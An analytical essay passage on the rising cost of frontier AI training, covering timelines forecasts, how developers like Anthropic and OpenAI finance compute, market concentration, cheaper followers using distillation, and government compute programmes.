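Meyer's headline suggested in April 2024 that training costs could "soon" become unbearable, but OpenAI, which spent $5.8 billion on compute that year, planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Lennart Heim had given a more careful warning, included in the article, that the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than US GDP by the mid-2030s. A cost that tripled every year from $140 billion in 2030 would pass US GDP at about the same time, so the trend has to break within a decade, but it could break at almost any cost below that.

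These failed predictions all put the plateau too early, but none of them put it at the cost of a fab. Their failure therefore supports only the claim that capabilities won't plateau before spending reaches that level.

### What surveys asked

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research. The panel received 475 survey responses, about two-thirds of them from academics, and 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

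The question was about reaching general intelligence, though people often cite this result as evidence that experts expect a plateau. Someone can expect every tenfold increase in compute to keep making models better at programming and still doubt that this will ever produce general intelligence. The question also specified no date or level of spending, and the meaning of "current approaches" was unclear because RL for reasoning was only a few months old. A respondent who answered "unlikely" might have been thinking only of larger pretraining runs.

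In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked a question closer to the returns proposition. They surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked some of them how AI progress would have differed if the previous decade had brought only half as much of various inputs, such as funding, data or researchers' effort. On average, respondents thought progress would have slowed most if the cost of computing had fallen only half as much. Their answers concern past progress and the effect of cheaper compute, not bigger budgets.

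In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has more than 300 members, how much of US electricity AI would use in 2030. The median answer was 7%, or about 34 gigawatts on average. If Patel's forecasts are right and the United States keeps its 70% share of new capacity, it will add 56 gigawatts across 2026 and 2027. Even if data centres drew only two-thirds of that on average, AI would pass the panel's 2030 figure about two years early.

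Forecasters made a similar mistake about revenue. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe a survey whose participants predicted that the AGI companies' combined revenue at the end of 2025 would be about half of what it actually was. They slightly overestimated capabilities, expecting a score of 88% on a programming benchmark where the best model reached 81%.

### Could AI improve quickly on a fixed stock of chips?

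The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless AI development is deliberately and substantially slowed. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

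Their biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic. They calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had given this a less than 4% chance. Extending recent trends gave them dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their main model, adjusted to fit METR's findings, gave February 2027. Most of these estimates rely on evidence from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look.

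Earlier in the year, slower growth in spending had a larger effect on the group's forecasts. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 if progress continued at its recent pace. When they allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

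Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has longer timelines than Kokotajlo. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between the two recorded by Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His timelines have also shortened since 2025, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that automating all remote work would take about 30 years.

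Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what would happen with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data. Kokotajlo thinks better AI would find ways to use the same chips more efficiently, which would produce still better AI, and that this loop would probably speed up progress a lot. Erdil agrees that the loop exists but doubts it would last long enough to produce, for example, ten years of progress in six months.

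An extension of the Whitfill model makes the disagreement more exact. Let A again be the efficiency of algorithms, and suppose that the amount of research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips is proportional to A. Then

growth rate of A ∝ A^(μ − β),

where μ measures how much extra research labour helps when compute for experiments is fixed, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If μ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is smaller, progress slows down. Erdil's example needs a 20-fold acceleration. With μ − β = 0.5, that takes a 400-fold gain in efficiency, but with μ − β = 0.2 it takes a gain of about 3 million. The loop could therefore be real and still run out of possible improvements before it became explosive.

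Neither forecast includes a plateau when spending reaches the cost of a fab. If Kokotajlo is right, capabilities could rise quickly even if budgets froze. If Erdil is right, most further progress will require more chips and data, so a limit on funding would slow it.

Both men also have interests at stake. Google sells compute and develops frontier models, and the AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause in AI development, a case that forecasts of rapid progress support. Their predictions for 2027 will be easier to judge than their motives. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

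## Which organisations can fund frontier training

Whether rising costs shut most organisations out of frontier AI depends on what they have to buy. A final training run costs about $0.5 billion if the developer already knows what to train and can rent the chips. A cluster of 100,000 recent chips costs about $6 billion, though *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives a lower range of $3–5 billion. An organisation would need about $50 billion a year to match all of a leading developer's computing, which is the amount OpenAI planned to spend in 2026.

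### Who can pay each price

| Organisation | Final run, $0.5 billion | Cluster, $6 billion | Year of compute, $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes, while revenue or investment keeps growing |
| SpaceX | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Yes | Yes | Not on announced budgets |
| Chinese AI startups | A few | Only by renting | No |
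| US and Chinese governments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other governments | Many | Some | Very few |
| Best-funded smaller startups | Yes | Only by renting | No |
| Universities | No | No | No |

Each of the four largest hyperscalers has budgeted at least $135 billion for capital spending in 2026, so any of them could afford all three. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on money from investors and customers. OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round in February 2026. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion that month. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May. SpaceX has invested about $49 billion in its Memphis campus but rents much of the capacity to Anthropic.

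Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, which is enough for several clusters. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capex of about $23 billion for 2026. Smaller Chinese developers have far less money. Zhipu and MiniMax each raised around $0.6 billion when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, about the cost of one final training run.

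The best-funded Western startups are in a slightly better position. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by a former OpenAI executive, raised $2 billion in July 2025, and France's Mistral raised €1.7 billion two months later. Two billion dollars would rent 130–200 megawatts of computing capacity for a year at the usual price, leaving nothing for staff or the following year. Some startups have stopped trying to keep pace. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra (2024, *Concentrating Intelligence*) think rising investment requirements played an important role in that deal and in similar ones involving Adept and Character.AI.

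Universities cannot afford even the final training run of a frontier model. The University of Texas at Austin announced a cluster of 600 H100s in January 2024, which was large for a university. That cluster would have needed 47 years to train xAI's Grok 4, which took 246 million H100-hours. In 2023 a US government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, on shared computing for all the country's AI researchers. Researchers tend to go where the chips are. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

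The yearly cost is often the obstacle for governments. Fifty billion dollars is less than 1% of US federal spending, but nearly twice the British government's research budget of £20.4 billion for 2025–26.

### Where the money comes from

Hyperscalers paid for most of the early AI build-out with cash from their other businesses, but that cash is no longer enough. Operating cash flow in 2025 was about $140 billion at Amazon, $165 billion at Alphabet and $116 billion at Meta, and each company's 2026 capex budget exceeds its 2025 figure. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies such as Google and Meta could at first divert money from share buybacks but now have to borrow. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI.

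OpenAI and Anthropic had no profitable older business to draw on, so they sold shares, often to their own suppliers. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024, and Anthropic spends heavily on Amazon's cloud. Grogan argues that such circular financing inflated costs and valuations. An investor that also sells computing to a startup earns more when the startup spends more, so it has less reason than an ordinary investor to press the startup to economise. By February 2026 Amazon valued its stake at $60.6 billion, using its own assumptions because Anthropic's shares had no public market price.

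The conflict of interest is real, but customers have paid for much more of the spending since Grogan wrote in March 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Some of that revenue comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which invest in Anthropic and also use its models.

Revenue now exceeds the cost of compute. Patel says OpenAI lost money on every use of GPT-4 when it served the model on Nvidia's older Hopper chips, even before counting research costs. Anthropic earned $2.07 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. It earned about $1.71 in the third quarter, when it bought expensive short-term capacity.

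### Renting instead of building

A developer that buys the equipment for 200 megawatts of computing capacity pays $8–10 billion before it earns anything from the chips. At usual prices, renting the same capacity costs $2–3 billion a year, and the developer can pay part of that from revenue as it comes in. Renting greatly reduces the money a developer needs at the start, though it may not be cheaper in the long run.

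According to Patel, a smaller cloud company first signs a contract lasting several years with an AI developer, then uses it to secure loans, and only then builds the data centre. The lenders are therefore relying on the developer's ability to keep paying. SpaceX and Meta are rich enough to build first and find customers later, which lets them charge more when capacity is short. SpaceX charged Google about $40 million a year per megawatt, enough to recover the cost of the equipment in roughly a year.

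Under its first SpaceX contract, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month in rent until May 2029, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. That adds up to the price of a $6 billion cluster about every five months, but because Anthropic is renting, it would not have to raise that sum in advance.

Anthropic's five-year leases on data centres run by partners, an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, fall between renting and owning. Forlini reports that suppliers may also help with the financing, with up to $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

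Renting computing makes a developer dependent on its competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, invest in it, buy its models and develop their own. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own needs first when chips are scarce and could learn about its plans from its orders. It has spent years writing software that moves work between Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, so that no single supplier can easily force it to accept bad terms.

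### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to paying for computing many years ahead, but most of its customers have committed to little future spending. In the first half of 2026, $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue came from enterprise customers who pay according to use. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* that many of these customers can cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services.

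Anthropic's obligations are far larger, at $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), published a week earlier, reports a further $150–175 billion in estimated payments that the total did not include at that time.

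At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic has revenue of $68 billion a year and spends about $22 billion on staff and other non-computing costs, excluding the non-cash charge. The $70.7 billion due for computing brings the year's costs to $93 billion. By this rough calculation, revenue has to average 37% above the third-quarter level to cover costs. It grew 47% between the second and third quarters, so one more quarter of growth at that rate would be enough.

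If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would be about $25 billion short in the first year. Its commitments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average $117 billion a year, so the yearly shortfall would then rise to about $72 billion. Even if the company still had all $95 billion it raised in February and May, the money would last only about two years.

Anthropic has some ways to reduce the bill. About $213.8 billion of the commitments are in agreements that allow termination or depend on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). The company could also try to pass unwanted capacity to another developer. This would work if Anthropic lost customers to a rival, because the rival would need more chips, but it would work badly if demand for AI fell everywhere, since rental prices would fall too.

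Anthropic is offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Such contracts would reduce the mismatch. Until more customers sign them, a company without a hyperscaler's other income can spend at this scale but may not be able to keep doing so through a bad year.

### The case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra describe frontier models as a classic case of economies of scale. As with a fab, the fixed cost is high and each additional use costs little. The same model can also write software, answer medical questions and plan holidays, so a company can spread the fixed cost across many markets.

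Suppose all developers together earn revenue R, keep a share m of it after the cost of serving users, and each need F a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support at most

n = mR/F

developers. If R is $200 billion, m is 60% and F is $30 billion, it can support four. If F doubles while revenue stays the same, only two can survive. Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, but they also note that better models enlarge the market. Recently the market has been winning. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, while its compute spending has been growing about fourfold. Growth in fixed costs alone therefore does not show that the number of frontier developers must fall.

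Other advantages could still favour the leaders. Users are slow to switch, and their data can improve a product, though with diminishing returns. Korinek and Vipra worry most about an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the first part of this loop already works, but nobody has shown that the loop lets one company keep increasing its lead.

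The leaders can also outbid competitors for chips. Anyone can serve a free model such as Moonshot's Kimi on rented chips and earn more than the usual $10–15 million a year per megawatt, according to Patel. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, so it can pay prices at which a company serving Kimi would lose money. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take about half of all new compute by the end of 2027.

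Patel's figures imply that even with half of new compute, the two companies will have only about 36 of the world's 130 gigawatts at that point, or 27%. If chips installed since the start of 2026 do three times as much work per watt as older ones, their share of compute is about a third. To control just over half of all compute by the end of 2028, they would need around three-quarters of that year's new compute, which Patel thinks would be difficult. They would also need to keep earning far more per megawatt than others, and Patel points out that this becomes harder when safety concerns or regulation keep their best models off the market.

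The market looks less concentrated to customers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures each layer of the industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of companies' squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by a layer's score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

| Layer | Score | Equivalent number of equal companies |
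|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 |

US authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index exceeds 1,800. By that standard, customers still have a choice of models, and control is tightest over the equipment and processes used to make the chips. But the index counts every provider that customers use, including those that follow the frontier at low cost, so it does not measure how many companies can advance the frontier.

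### Followers on smaller budgets

Patel estimates that the leading Chinese developers, apart from ByteDance, have at most 100–200 megawatts each. At usual prices, that much capacity is worth $1–3 billion a year, or 2–6% of OpenAI's planned spending. Anthropic pretrained Mythos with slightly less than 200 megawatts. A Chinese developer with the same capacity could in principle attempt a similar run if its chips were as efficient as Anthropic's, but it would have to suspend its other research and stop serving users for two months.

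These companies have nevertheless stayed close behind. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. British and American government evaluators tested its hacking skills, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. On another test, of 41 tasks, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average.

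Kimi K3 was clearly the best open-weight model in that hacking evaluation, but it was also clearly behind the frontier. The evaluators had turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the versions customers use would probably have scored lower. The gap may also be smaller for skills other than hacking.

Grogan makes the stronger claim that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 showed expensive training to be unnecessary. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests for a reported cost of under $6 million, about a thousandth of what Amodei had predicted for frontier models in 2025–2026. But that cost covers only the final training run of V3, R1's base network, and DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. R1 also came out after OpenAI had shown that RL could produce such a model, and it scored 3 points below o1 on the Epoch Capabilities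 Index, so it showed only that following the leading lab was cheap.

One cheap way to follow frontier developers is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many thousands of questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. Its model then does not have to discover successful solutions by trial and error.

DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation in its 2025 paper on R1. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model with large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) and another on examples written by R1. The RL copy solved 47% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, while the distilled copy solved 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical, but that going beyond existing models might still require stronger base models and more RL.

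Distillation requires access to the model being copied. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, which OpenAI's terms of service prohibit. Developers can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and hiding a model's full reasoning. They can also use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Patel thinks a six-month delay would matter more if progress accelerated, because outsiders would be copying a model much further behind the developers' best internal ones.

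### Last year's frontier and this year's

About every eight months, better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance. If the compute a dollar buys also grows 1.4-fold a year, the cost of reproducing an existing model falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that cost $500 million would cost about $125 million to reproduce a year later and $32 million after two years.

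Better methods reduce the cost of matching an existing model, while the price of a new frontier run grows 2.4-fold a year. A developer one year behind would so pay about a tenth as much as the leader for its final training run, and a developer two years behind would pay about a ninetieth. These figures are rough because the estimate of savings from better methods comes from pretraining before 2024 and assumes that followers know the methods. Distillation could reduce followers' costs further.

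The leader also pays for experiments that fail. A follower can skip many of those experiments by reading published papers and studying the finished model. The relevant price for setting the frontier is therefore $50 billion, even though the final run costs about 1% of that. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers that had passed the original GPT-4 by November 2024, twenty months after its release, but far fewer were competing to set new records.

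Lower-cost followers threaten leading developers financially if customers are content with last year's models. So far, many customers have wanted newer ones, and Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year when capable open-weight models were free to download. If customers became less willing to pay for small improvements, leading developers would have to either cut their spending or recover their costs before followers caught up.

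### How a model differs from a fab

Rising costs drove all but three companies out of leading-edge chipmaking, but AI developers own a different kind of asset. A fab stays useful for a long time. TSMC still sells wafers made on processes it introduced more than a decade ago, long after writing off the equipment. AI chips lose about 28% of their value each year, or nearly three-quarters over four years. Even so, owners will keep old chips running as long as the rent exceeds the cost of power and upkeep, and rental prices rose in early 2026. When computing is scarce, it is therefore too strong to argue, as *Photons = Tokens* (2026) does, that each new generation makes installed chips obsolete. The paper cites Nvidia's claim that Blackwell can run some large models up to 30 times as fast as Hopper.

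A trained model may lose its value faster than the chips it was trained on, because a better model can replace it within months. Frequent replacement gives newcomers more chances to catch up, but it also forces the leader to keep spending. A developer that skips a generation may be left with a model no better than those competitors give away, whereas a chipmaker that skips one can still earn money from its existing fab.

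Models are also much easier to copy than fabs. The trained parameters are a file, and anyone who obtains it can run the model on suitable hardware. Even without the file, distillation can reproduce some of the model's abilities. Nobody can copy a fab by studying its chips, and even chipmakers that use ASML's machines get different results, because much of the skill lies in tuning thousands of manufacturing steps.

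The third difference is that a new AI developer can rent the computing it needs, whereas a new chipmaker has to build its own fab. In this respect OpenAI and Anthropic are more like Nvidia, which owns no fabs, than like TSMC. If cloud companies rented computing to everyone on equal terms, many developers could compete even if a few companies owned most of the data centres. But unlike TSMC, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX compete with their customers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a cloud company can reserve scarce chips for itself and build its own model into software that customers already use.

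xAI shows what fast entry can and cannot achieve. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and 17 months later it released a model that ranked third on a popular leaderboard. No newcomer has reached the front of chipmaking that quickly. By May 2026, however, it had agreed to rent its entire first Colossus data centre to Anthropic. Money and rapid construction had brought xAI to the frontier, but Anthropic could earn more from the chips.

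### Public money

Governments have a reason to fund frontier training even if private companies offer better models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. International access to Fable returned on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that foreign governments now know they can lose access to a frontier model within days, with no contract to protect them.

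Several countries are building their own capacity. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has a framework agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus. Saudi Arabia's state-backed HUMAIN plans to spend more than $100 billion and aims for 2.2 gigawatts. The European Union hopes to mobilise €200 billion, partly for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each.

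These programmes can pay for a cluster, and the Gulf states can pay for several. Staying at the frontier is harder. All five European sites together would have about 500,000 chips, while Woodward and Rogoyski put SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone at 550,000. Europe would also have to keep replacing its chips and run them on electricity that costs industry about twice as much as in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always match the previous year's frontier models, but that only the United States and China are credibly on course for independent frontier capability.

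Building data centres locally does not end a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that about 70% of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually an American one. The UAE accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for its agreement.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a cheaper approach for most countries. For tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government can buy enough chips to run open-weight models for its most sensitive work. Its models would be weaker than those of the frontier developers, but no company could switch them off. New models might become unavailable, because China could prevent its companies from releasing them, and by July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A government that wants models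 no company can switch off should therefore keep its own copies.

Allied governments could instead pool their money. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to carry out frontier training runs. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot succeeded and eventually absorb competing projects. Belfield argues that it would be more secure and legitimate than a race between companies or countries, and that members would join to get access to advanced chips.

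Belfield expects frontier runs to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by 2030, and the partnership would have to compete for chips with companies that have already ordered years ahead. Allies would also have to trust Washington not to cut them off, which is harder after June 2026. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, for a similar reason, even though the United States already offered GPS. If most frontier research were in one project, one bad decision or successful theft could affect all of it. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the partnership would be much weaker if scaling stopped working or better algorithms made huge data centres unnecessary.

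Regulation could widen access for much less money. Korinek and Vipra discuss requiring developers to share research results and give outsiders timely access to their best models. They also discuss banning unfair discrimination between customers, as the law does for electricity companies. Such a ban would help businesses that use frontier models, much as TSMC's willingness to serve any customer helped companies without fabs. Sharing research would help rival developers more directly, but it would reduce the reward for discoveries, and Korinek and Vipra warn that it could spread dangerous capabilities.
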